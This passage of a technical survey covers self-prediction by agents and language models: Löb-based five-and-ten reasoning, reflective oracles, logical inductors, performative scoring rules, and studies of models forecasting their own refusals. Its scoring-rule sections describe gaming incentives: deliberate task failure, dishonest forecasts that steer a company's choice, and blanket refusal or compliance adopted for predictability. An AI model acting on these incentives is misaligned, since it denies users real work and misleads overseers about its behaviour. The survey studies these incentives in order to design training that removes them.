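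Joyce and Jenann Ismael, who hold a view similar to Velleman's, compare an agent's self-fulfilling beliefs about its choices to promises. The comparison seems useful for self-forecasts. If an assistant could make either "I will refuse" or "I will comply" true by believing it, the company would learn from the forecast what the assistant had decided. It would then make more sense to ask whether the decision was right than to ask for evidence that the forecast was accurate.

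### The five-and-ten problem

Tamsin can at least consider both of her options, but an agent that reasons about itself by proving theorems can lock itself into the worse option without trying the better one. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discussed in their 2019 work on agents that are part of the world they reason about.

An agent has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it keeps the one it takes. It knows its own program and the rules of the problem. Before choosing, it searches for a proof that "if I take the $5 bill, I get x, and if I take the $10 bill, I get y", for some x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5 bill. Otherwise it takes the $10 bill. This rule seems sensible, because the agent takes the smaller bill only if it has proved that doing so is better.

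Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get $0". In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true as long as the agent doesn't take the $10 bill, even though it looks false. The agent can then reason as follows.

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. My search will find it, and I will take the $5 bill.
3. I will then get $5, so the first half of S is true. I won't take the $10 bill, so the second half is true as well.
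4. So if S has a proof, S is true.

Step 4 implies that S has a proof, even though it doesn't state this directly. In 1955, Martin Löb proved that if a system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. This result is called Löb's theorem. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5 bill.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof of S. The theorem assumes the system can prove that if S has a proof, then S is true, so S is true. The system has now shown that if L has a proof, S is true. This is what L means, so the system has proved L. It can therefore prove that L has a proof, and S follows.

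This form of the theorem assumes that the search can run for as long as necessary. Andrew Critch later proved a version for proofs of limited length, so an agent that eventually stops searching can have the same problem.

The agent's reasoning contains no errors, and its forecast that it will take the $5 bill is always right. Its belief that taking the $10 bill would give it nothing never counts against its calibration, because it never takes that bill and so never tests the belief. An agent that used probabilities could go wrong in the same way. The expected payoff from taking the $10 bill is an average over the cases in which the agent takes it. If the agent is certain that it won't, the usual formula divides by zero and doesn't constrain what the agent believes about the payoff.

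### Occasional random choices

One remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally chooses at random. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to pick between the two bills on 1% of its turns. Even if it starts convinced that the $10 bill is worthless, it will take that bill about once every 200 turns and find that it pays $10. If it bases its later choices on average payoffs instead of proofs, it will soon prefer the $10 bill.

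The agent keeps exploring after it has learned this. It still takes the $5 bill on 0.5% of its turns, which costs it an average of 2.5 cents per turn. That loss is small, but exploration may be unacceptable for other choices. An assistant that explored in this way would answer one in 200 of the requests about nerve agents that it had already decided to refuse.

The agent also must be unable to predict its own coin tosses. If it knew before choosing that this turn wasn't random, it could again be certain that it wouldn't take one of the bills. Because it can't predict the tosses, its best forecast of taking the $5 bill is 0.5%.

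A more serious problem is that an action can have different results when the agent takes it at random. In one version of the Troll Bridge puzzle, which Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses at random, but not if it crosses for a good reason. An agent that begins by avoiding the bridge crosses it only at random, and the bridge explodes every time. The agent's forecast that crossing will end badly matches every crossing it has made, so it never crosses on purpose, although that would be safe.

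Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy in 2011 that doesn't use random choices. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. A proof system that proves only true statements can never produce such a proof, because the agent would make the proven statement false. The rule builds something like Levi's weak thesis into the program, since the agent can't rule out an option by proof before choosing. The rule doesn't help an agent that merely thinks an option very unlikely, and such an agent could keep a false belief about the option forever.

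### Reflective oracles

Even an agent that tries all its options may have trouble predicting itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent will sometimes be unpredictable to someone who knows everything about it, even if it never chooses at random. This could happen with the contrarian agent from earlier sections, which can look up any prediction of its behavior and do the opposite.

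In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a way around this, called a reflective oracle. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions about computer programs, all of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may consult the oracle while it runs, and may ask about itself. The oracle follows three rules.

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
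- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with whatever chance of a yes keeps all its answers consistent.

Suppose an assistant asks the oracle whether the assistant's probability of refusing is greater than 0.5, then complies if the answer is yes and refuses if it is no. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would answer yes and the assistant would always comply, a contradiction. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would answer no and the assistant would always refuse, also a contradiction. So the probability must be exactly 0.5, and the oracle must answer yes half the time.

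The oracle may answer yes and no with unequal probabilities. Suppose the assistant refuses 90% of the time after a no and 20% of the time after a yes. Its overall probability of refusing must again be 0.5, so the oracle's probability q of answering yes must satisfy 0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.5, which gives q = 4/7. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable probabilities exist for all programs at once, including programs that query the oracle about each other.

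A forecast of 0.5 is correct here because the contrary assistant sees only the oracle's random yes or no, so it can't respond to the probability itself. When it could read the probability, no forecast was self-consistent. Someone who saw the oracle's answer could still predict the assistant perfectly, so 0.5 is the best forecast only for someone who hasn't seen that answer.

When players use a reflective oracle to predict each other and each chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, they play a Nash equilibrium. If a player is indifferent between two actions, the oracle's random answers determine how often they choose each one. If an agent asks the oracle whether its own probability of acting is above 0.5, and acts if the answer is yes, there are several fixed points, and different reflective oracles give different answers.

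No computer program can be a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can approach one through a series of revised answers, but nobody can tell in general when an answer has become final.

### Logical inductors

In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues published a method called logical induction, which can run on an ordinary computer but is far too slow for practical use. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own calculations, and improves them the longer it runs. It therefore models Hájek's deliberator, who has not yet worked out everything that follows from what they know.

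A logical inductor works like a market. Each day, it assigns every statement a probability, which is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are all the computer programs that can decide on their trades reasonably quickly. By definition, no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. To ensure this, the inductor uses a fixed-point theorem each day to find prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out.

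Suppose that every day there is a new statement that means "today's price for this statement is below 80 cents". The statement is true if the inductor sets the price below 80 cents and false otherwise, so it behaves like the contrarian with a threshold of 0.8.

If the price were 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell a share on each of those days and never pay anything out. If it were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying shares that turn out to be worth $1. Both traders would make unlimited profits, so the price must eventually stay between 75 and 85 cents. The same argument works for any narrower range around 80 cents, so the price approaches 80 cents.

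The statements also have to be true about 80% of the time. If they were true 90% of the time at prices near 80 cents, a trader who bought a share every day would gain about 10 cents a day on average.

A trader who could buy whenever the price was just below 80 cents and sell whenever it was just above would always win. The rules prevent this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. The result resembles the contrarian case, where alternating near a threshold kept the forecasts smoothly calibrated, though not calibrated in the ordinary sense.

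Garrabrant and colleagues describe a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are in the claim "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, your confidence in this claim will be below 80%." Becoming sure that the claim is true would make it false, and becoming sure that it is false would make it true. You can avoid being predictably wrong only by keeping your confidence so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a value above or below it.

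A logical inductor doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem by itself. The agent could offer bets on what will happen if it takes the $10 bill and cancel them whenever it takes the $5 bill. But if it never takes the $10 bill, all the bets are canceled and no trader can profit from mistaken prices. The agent therefore still needs exploration or something similar.

### Where ordinary probability applies

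In a 2018 post, Garrabrant used self-referential statements like these to argue that Bayesian probability suits only things that one's beliefs can't affect. He imagines the world as a network of causes in which the agent is one node. Some facts affect the agent, and it can observe them. The agent affects other facts, whether or not it wants to, including the truth of "you give this sentence a probability below one half". The remaining facts neither affect the agent nor depend on it, and Garrabrant thinks ordinary probability is meant for those.

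The usual arguments for obeying the laws of probability assume that the facts stay the same whatever anyone believes. One argument is that if someone's probabilities break the laws, there is some other set that would be more accurate in every possible case. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.9 to acting and 0.2 to not acting, which add up to more than 1. The squared errors total 0.05 if it acts and 1.45 if it doesn't. Changing the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15 lowers these totals to 0.045 and 1.445, so the change seems to help either way.

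But suppose the agent acts only when its forecast of acting is at least 0.88. It then acts under the original forecasts, with an error of 0.05, but not under the corrected ones, which have an error of 1.445. Forecasts of 1 and 0 would obey the laws of probability and have no error, but the usual argument doesn't lead to them because it leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome.

Garrabrant suggests that this may be why logical inductors don't seem entirely Bayesian. His argument also supports part of Levi's position, since he and Levi both hold that probability works differently for things an agent controls. Garrabrant wonders whether it makes sense to say that an agent knows such things.

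He adds that it may be possible to split a fact the agent partly controls into a part it controls and a part it doesn't. For example, whether a user is asking for help with a nerve agent or with school chemistry doesn't depend on the assistant's forecast. The assistant can therefore estimate this from evidence in the ordinary way, even if its probability of refusing also depends on the number it states.

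## What a forecaster gains by changing the outcome

People who pay or train forecasters usually score them, and a forecaster that wants a good score may do better by saying something it doesn't believe. Proper scoring rules are meant to prevent this. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If an event has probability q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

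(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecaster can't change this term, so they do best by reporting p = q, which makes the first term zero. When an agent reads its forecast before acting, q becomes f(p), so the forecast changes both terms.

### A worked example

The mild conformist acts with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Substituting this for q gives an expected Brier score of 0.2 + 0.1p. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 0 gets the best score, even though the agent then acts 20% of the time.

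| Forecast p | Probability of acting | Miscalibration, (p − f(p))² | Unpredictability, f(p)(1 − f(p)) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.023 | 0.248 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.30 |

The self-consistent forecast, 0.4, scores 0.24. Lowering the forecast to 0 reduces the score to 0.20, because it adds 0.04 for miscalibration but subtracts 0.08 by making the agent act 20% of the time instead of 40%, which is easier to predict. If the act is refusing a request, an assistant that minimized this score would forecast that it never refuses, but would refuse 20% of requests.

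### How far the best forecast is from the truth

Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function f under which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but a different forecast scores better. Their proof starts from f(p) = p, which makes every forecast self-consistent. A strictly proper rule gives some of these forecasts better scores than others. Reducing the slope of f to slightly below 1 leaves only one self-consistent forecast. A forecast that scored better than this one before the change is now slightly wrong, but its score barely changes, so it still scores better.

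They also prove that under mild assumptions the best forecast is almost never self-consistent. For the Brier score, the reason is that a small increase in p, starting from a self-consistent forecast, changes the expected score at the rate

f′(p) × (1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of f. Unless this rate is zero, the forecaster can improve its score by moving slightly up or down. The rate is zero only if f is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 0.5, and a smooth response function picked at random has no chance of meeting either condition exactly. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are exceptions. If an agent never acts after a forecast of 0, that forecast is both honest and unbeatable.

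The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the behavior. Let L be the steepest slope of f, ignoring its sign. For the Brier score and a single probability, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|.

The error is therefore at most L/2, and it is small when the forecast has little influence or the best forecast is close to 0.5. If L is below 1, the best forecast is within L/(1 − L) × |p − 0.5| of the self-consistent one. For the mild conformist, the error is 0.2, within a bound of 0.25, and the distance between the two forecasts is 0.4, within a bound of 0.5.

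The limit on the error also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, limits the error to about 0.22 × L. Under this rule, the mild conformist does best by forecasting about 0.18, and it then acts 29% of the time.

If there are only two outcomes and L is known, designers can make the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with a rule whose penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with p. If the penalty is proportional to e^(50p), for example, the mild conformist's best forecast is 0.42 and it acts 41% of the time. But the same small misreport is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees such small errors must have penalties that vary exponentially, and they warn that an AI trained on one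 might predict badly wherever the penalties are small.

The exponential rule also makes the forecaster prefer some self-consistent forecasts to others. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers' reactions make forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% self-consistent. The Brier score rates 10% and 90% equally. The exponential rule gives its best score to 90%, so the AI would score best by making a bank run likely. Designers could reverse this by scoring the probability of no run instead, but they would have to know in advance which outcome they wanted.

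With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given L. This limit would apply to an assistant that forecasts whether it will refuse, comply or ask a question. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear response functions with five outcomes. On average, the forecast with the best Brier score was a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

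### Drift and reversion

The direction of the error depends on how the agent responds. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) compares two models that both start from r, the probability of the event if the forecast had no influence on it.

- In the drift model, the event moves toward the forecast, so f(p) = αp + (1 − α)r, where α is the strength of the influence. The mild conformist is an example, with α = 0.5 and r = 0.4.
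- In the reversion model, confident forecasts push the event toward 50%. Chan's example is an election in which supporters stay at home because a forecast says their candidate is almost certain to win. Here f(p) = 0.5w + (1 − w)r, and the weight w = 4(p − 0.5)² rises from 0 at a forecast of 0.5 to 1 at a forecast of 0 or 1.

The table shows both models for an agent that would act 80% of the time without any influence.

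| Model | Self-consistent forecast | Best Brier forecast | Probability of acting after the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, α = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Reversion | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Under drift, the forecaster can make the agent more predictable by exaggerating its forecast. Under reversion, a confident forecast makes the agent less predictable, so the forecaster does better by reporting less confidence than it has. Developers who know only that an assistant reacts to its forecasts therefore can't tell whether those forecasts are likely to be too extreme or too cautious.

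Chan considers adding audits, with an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and r. If the penalty is k(p − 0.4)², the mild conformist's best forecast becomes 0.4 − 0.05/k, which is 0.35 for k = 1 and 0.395 for k = 10. No penalty of this kind brings the forecast to exactly 0.4. Paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying on the audit alone does work, because the forecaster then gains nothing by changing the outcome.

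Chan notes that auditors would need to know something about r, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. Both problems seem manageable for a language model, since developers can estimate r from sealed records and include the penalty in training. But under reversion, the audit would still reward the wrong number. The agent in the table would have to report 0.80 to avoid the penalty, and after reading that number it would act only 69% of the time.

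### Forecasts conditional on something else

A conditional forecast, such as one refusal rate with a human reviewer and another without, can be correct even when no single forecast is. Boeken and colleagues define the property that makes this work. Let Y be the outcome, F the forecast and A the variable that the forecast is conditional on. The target is forecast-invariant if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

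where do(F) means that someone sets the forecast to F and changes nothing else. In words, once A is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if forecasters know only which variables can affect which, they can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only when A blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome.

Even a proper scoring rule may not reward honesty. Suppose an assistant can attempt a programming task with either of two methods, which succeed 50% and 25% of the time, and the company picks whichever method has the higher forecast. If the assistant is honest, the company picks the first method, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the assistant instead forecasts 20% for the first method and the true 25% for the second, the company picks the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast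 is never scored because nobody tries the first method. Boeken and colleagues prove that in general no ordinary scoring rule that rewards accuracy avoids this problem.

One solution is to reward the assistant for the result of the company's decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies payments that make an expert honestly reveal the best action and a forecast for it. In the programming example, the assistant would earn a reward whenever the task succeeded, so its expected reward would be highest if the company used the better method. This reward alone wouldn't make the forecast exact, because a forecast of 90% for the first method would lead to the same choice. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a reward for accuracy on the chosen method, which must be small enough that the assistant never gains by steering the company to a worse method.

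For self-prediction, the harder requirement to meet is forecast invariance, which means that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. For example, it fails if the assistant does the work itself and tries harder after an optimistic forecast.

### Scoring only the miscalibration

Boeken and colleagues also propose a score that works without forecast invariance, as long as a correct forecast exists. It drops the unpredictability term from the Brier score and keeps only the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The true probability is unknown, so the scorer estimates the gap from n ≥ 2 outcomes that followed the same forecast. If the event happened in a fraction a of them, the estimate is

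(a − p)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for the chance difference between a and f(p). For the mild conformist, the estimate is correct on average, at 0.04 for a forecast of 0 and zero for a forecast of 0.4, so the honest forecast again does best.

This method seems well suited to language models because developers can run a model many times on the same request with the same forecast in its context, whereas a person would remember having faced the decision before. Because each request gets its own set of runs, an assistant couldn't do well by always stating its overall refusal rate. However, all self-consistent forecasts score equally well, so the strong conformist can pick either a low or a high refusal rate.

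### Sealing the forecast during scoring

Another approach is to score only sealed forecasts. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed something similar for AI systems that answer questions. The system earns a score only when nobody reads its answer, so it has no reason to choose an answer for its effects.

If the company does this with its assistant, f is flat on every occasion that counts toward the score, and the Brier score rewards honesty again. The forecasts then describe how the assistant behaves when it hasn't read a forecast. Under drift, this is also the self-consistent forecast, so it would stay accurate if the company later showed it to the assistant, but under reversion, showing it would make it wrong.

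Sealing a forecast so that the model can't read it before acting doesn't stop the model from making its behavior easier to predict. If the same model produces both the forecast and the act, and training rewards it for matching them, it can adopt a simple policy such as always refusing. One instance can then forecast a refusal and another can refuse, without exchanging any information.

### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

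Developers can also leave the forecast visible but train the model as if the outcome didn't depend on it. A training algorithm adjusts the forecast p according to whether raising it would raise or lower the expected Brier score. If the algorithm treats the probability of acting as a fixed number q, the score changes at the rate 2(p − q). Since q is actually f(p), training pushes the forecast toward f(p) and stops only when the two are equal. For the mild conformist, this happens at 0.4. If the algorithm included the forecast's effect on the outcome, the score would rise with p at a constant rate of 0.1, so training would push the forecast down to 0.

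Machine-learning researchers call the first method a stop-gradient because the calculation deliberately leaves out one path of influence. Like repeated retraining, it leads to a nearby self-consistent forecast if the behavior responds weakly enough to changes in the forecast around that point. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this method because it doesn't push the model toward whichever self-consistent forecast scores better.

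Ordinary training on past outcomes already works this way, since it moves each forecast toward what happened. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't, because an algorithm that tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score well will settle on forecasts near 0, which score best, even without any information about why they do.

Developers can also reintroduce the incentive through other choices. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an automated search over learning algorithms, which would favor any algorithm that found the higher-scoring dishonest forecasts. A company could make the same mistake by training several versions of an assistant and keeping the one with the best Brier score on visible forecasts.

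### When the forecaster also controls the act

The mild conformist has a fixed response function, so it can influence its behavior only through the number it states. An agent that chooses its forecast and its act together has more options. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) describes a worker who must photograph a place tomorrow, either in the daytime or at night. The worker forecasts which time, sees the weather, and then decides. The table shows how much the worker values each option.

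| | Sunny (70% likely) | Cloudy (20%) | Rainy (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The person who requested the photograph pays the worker according to a strictly proper rule. If the largest payment is 5, the worker does best to forecast a 90% chance of daytime and to work at night only if it rains. If the largest payment is 10, the worker does best to forecast daytime with certainty and work in the daytime whatever the weather. On a rainy day, the worker then gives up an option worth 8 for one worth 0 to collect the payment of 10.

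The worker's forecast is calibrated in both cases. Oka and colleagues prove that when an agent chooses its forecast and plan to maximize its total payoff, strictly proper rules are the only ones that always make the forecast match the behavior. The larger payment therefore left the forecast just as honest but led the worker to change the behavior to fit a more confident forecast.

A Brier score gives an assistant an incentive to make its own behavior more predictable. If the assistant refuses a fraction r of some kind of borderline request and forecasts r each time, its expected score is r(1 − r). At r = 0.4 this is 0.24, but if it refuses all of these requests or none of them, it is 0, the best possible score. An assistant trained on this score might stop judging borderline requests individually because a blanket policy is easier to predict.

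Sometimes people want a forecaster to do what it forecast. Oka and colleagues suggest that electricity suppliers and shuttle bus operators could pay customers for accurate forecasts of their own use, which would let the companies keep less capacity in reserve. In their simulations of unexpected events, larger payments made agents more likely to choose an action they had said was possible. An assistant that says it will finish a report by noon should likewise treat the forecast as a commitment, if the user wants the report by then.

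The incentive is harmful when the forecast outcome is worse than what the agent could otherwise achieve. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will launch successfully could reward employees for sabotaging the launch. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, consider a milder case, in which a worker forecasts how long a task will take and can slow down but can't work faster than their best. Suppose the worker could finish in 4 hours but forecasts 6. If the score is minus the squared error, finishing in 4 hours scores −4 and finishing in 6 scores 0, so the worker scores higher by idling for two hours.

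Bacon and colleagues fix this by adding a term that depends only on the completion time. It doesn't affect which forecast is best, but it can make finishing sooner always worthwhile. If tasks take at most 10 hours, one suitable score is

−(x̂ − x)² + x² − 25x,

where x̂ is the forecast and x is the completion time. Each extra hour now lowers the score by at least 5 points, whatever the forecast was. The worker who forecast 6 hours scores −88 by finishing in 4 and −114 by waiting until 6.

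The same idea applies to an assistant that forecasts whether it will complete a task. Suppose its best attempt would succeed with probability r, and it earns a bonus B for success minus the Brier score. With an honest forecast, its expected reward is

Br − r(1 − r) = r(r − (1 − B)).

If the assistant fails on purpose and forecasts 0, its reward is zero. Without a bonus for success, deliberate failure beats any attempt that isn't certain to succeed. With a bonus of B = 0.5, the assistant gains by failing whenever its chance of success, r, is below 0.5. With B = 1, the expected reward from trying is r², so a better chance of success always helps.

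*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward with B = 1 to train a language model that answers a question and then states its confidence. The paper points out that replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would remove the protection, because the logarithmic penalty for a wrong forecast has no upper limit. With the logarithmic score and a bonus of 1, the model would earn more reward on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

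The bonus also works if the assistant has to state its forecast before it starts. After a forecast of p, the assistant scores B − (1 − p)² if it succeeds and −p² if it fails, a difference of B − 1 + 2p. A bonus slightly above 1 therefore makes success worth more than failure after every possible forecast, including 0.

For tasks, success is always the better outcome, so a fixed bonus for success is enough. For refusals, a bonus for complying would reward the assistant for answering questions about nerve agents, and a bonus for refusing would reward it for turning away chemistry students. The company would have to reward the right response to each request, so someone would have to judge the responses as well as check the forecasts.

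## How well language models predict their own actions and refusals

Experimenters can use sealed forecasts to measure how well a model knows its own behavior without the forecast influencing that behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted whether it would refuse a request with almost 96% accuracy, but models' estimates of how often they would lie, cheat or give in to pressure had almost no relation to what they did. Much of the difference depends on whether general knowledge of how AI models behave is enough to make the forecast.

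### Predicting a property of one answer

In 2024, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a single prompt. They didn't ask for the answer itself because a model could then have ignored the hypothetical wording and answered the prompt. For example, they asked what the second character of the model's response would be if it had to complete a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u". They also asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

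Binder and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, language models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. They then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on sets of prompts left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test for privileged access, they also trained each model on the same number of examples of another model's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Since each model was better at predicting itself, the gap can't be due to one of them being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5's advantage in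 predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

The experiment also measured calibration without asking for probabilities. Suppose a model that is asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, so a calibrated model that is repeatedly asked to predict the second character should answer "a" 70% of the time. On one set of prompts about animals, training Llama on its own behavior reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training it on another model's behavior reduced the gap only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so the model must have learned about the other probabilities some other way. Llama's improvement was smaller on other properties. This kind of calibration also doesn't imply that the model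 could answer "70%" if asked for a probability.

After training GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no questions about the model's own behavior. On prompts where the fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o's answers, its forecasts matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on memorized facts about itself, its forecasts should have matched the old answers more often.

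Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by computing the start of its answer internally and then identifying the property from it. This would explain why the method failed for long responses. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character, perhaps because they can't compute a whole review before writing their first word. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access. They argue that it wouldn't show that a model monitors its own internal states, because the model may only be doing the computation it would do anyway.

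The advantage also disappeared for a behavior that developers care about more. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were correct 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o's.

### Self-prediction without training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage in models that had not been trained in self-prediction. In their benchmark, a model predicts a particular word of its response, from the first to the tenth, or the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Two other tasks run in the opposite direction. In one, the model reads its own response and identifies which of five similarly worded questions produced it. In the other, it gives clues to a secret word, and a fresh instance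 of the same model tries to guess the word.

Averaged over the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is a weaker test than Binder and colleagues' comparison, though, because the other models had not seen examples of the target model's behavior. Another model given a record of the target's past answers might have done just as well.

The dilemma task tests whether a model can predict a decision it has not yet reasoned through. Naphade and colleagues ran each dilemma ten times with reasoning to estimate how often the model chose each option. They compared these frequencies with the model's forecast and its immediate choice, both made without reasoning. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

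This could show foresight, but the measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also favors less certain predictions. If a model chooses option A 70% of the time after reasoning, an immediate choice that puts 99% on A has a divergence of 0.78, while a forecast of 50% has a divergence of only 0.08, even though it contains no information about which option the model prefers. A model might therefore score better just because the question about its future choice made it less certain.

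### Predicting refusals

Refusals are a more practical target. Gondil gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm. The requests had five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request had three wordings, so each model made about 900 forecasts. The model predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Gondil compared this sealed forecast with what the model did, counting partial refusals as refusals.

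Accuracy alone doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes, so Gondil also used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. The hit rate is the share of refused requests for which the model had forecast a refusal. The false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had wrongly forecast one. The measures are

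d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction x of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28.

Suppose each request produces an internal signal of how likely the model is to refuse, and the model forecasts a refusal whenever this signal is above some cutoff. The sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the signals are for requests it refuses and requests it answers. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff, and a negative value means the model forecasts refusals too readily. For example, if an assistant forecasts a refusal for 90% of the requests it refuses (the hit rate) and 20% of those it answers (the false-alarm rate), then d′ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and c = −½ (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. An assistant that guessed at random would have equal hit and false-alarm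 rates, so its d′ would be 0.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Llama had a higher d′ than GPT-5.2 but was less accurate, because it forecast far too many refusals. It was right 98.9% of the time about requests it almost always refused, but only 68.7% of the time about those it almost never refused. Developers could correct much of this without changing Llama, by counting only its stronger forecasts of refusal as predictions that it will refuse. The ECE values are less direct evidence than the accuracies, because they depend on how the models' five-point confidence ratings are converted into probabilities.

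All four models predicted their own behavior less accurately near the boundary between answering and refusing. GPT-5.2's forecasts were 96.4% accurate for requests it refused at most 20% of the time, but 66.0% accurate for those it refused 20% to 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 77.8%. This drop is partly unavoidable. With three wordings per request, a refusal rate between 20% and 40% normally means that the model refused one wording and answered two. If it makes the same forecast for all three, it can be right about at most two, or 67%. The use of three wordings also explains why Gondil found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil interprets this scarcity as a sign that models' behavior is rarely ambiguous.

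A calibrated model would express less confidence in these cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so to some extent. It gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its forecasts, and 98.3% of those were right, so a company could send the remaining 15% to human reviewers. GPT-5.2's ratings were much less useful, because its most confident forecasts were right 89.8% of the time, barely more often than its forecasts overall.

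The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. When Gondil counted only full refusals, these models' accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's fell to 56.8%. A model can't predict its refusals well without knowing which responses the experimenter will count as refusals.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI assistants

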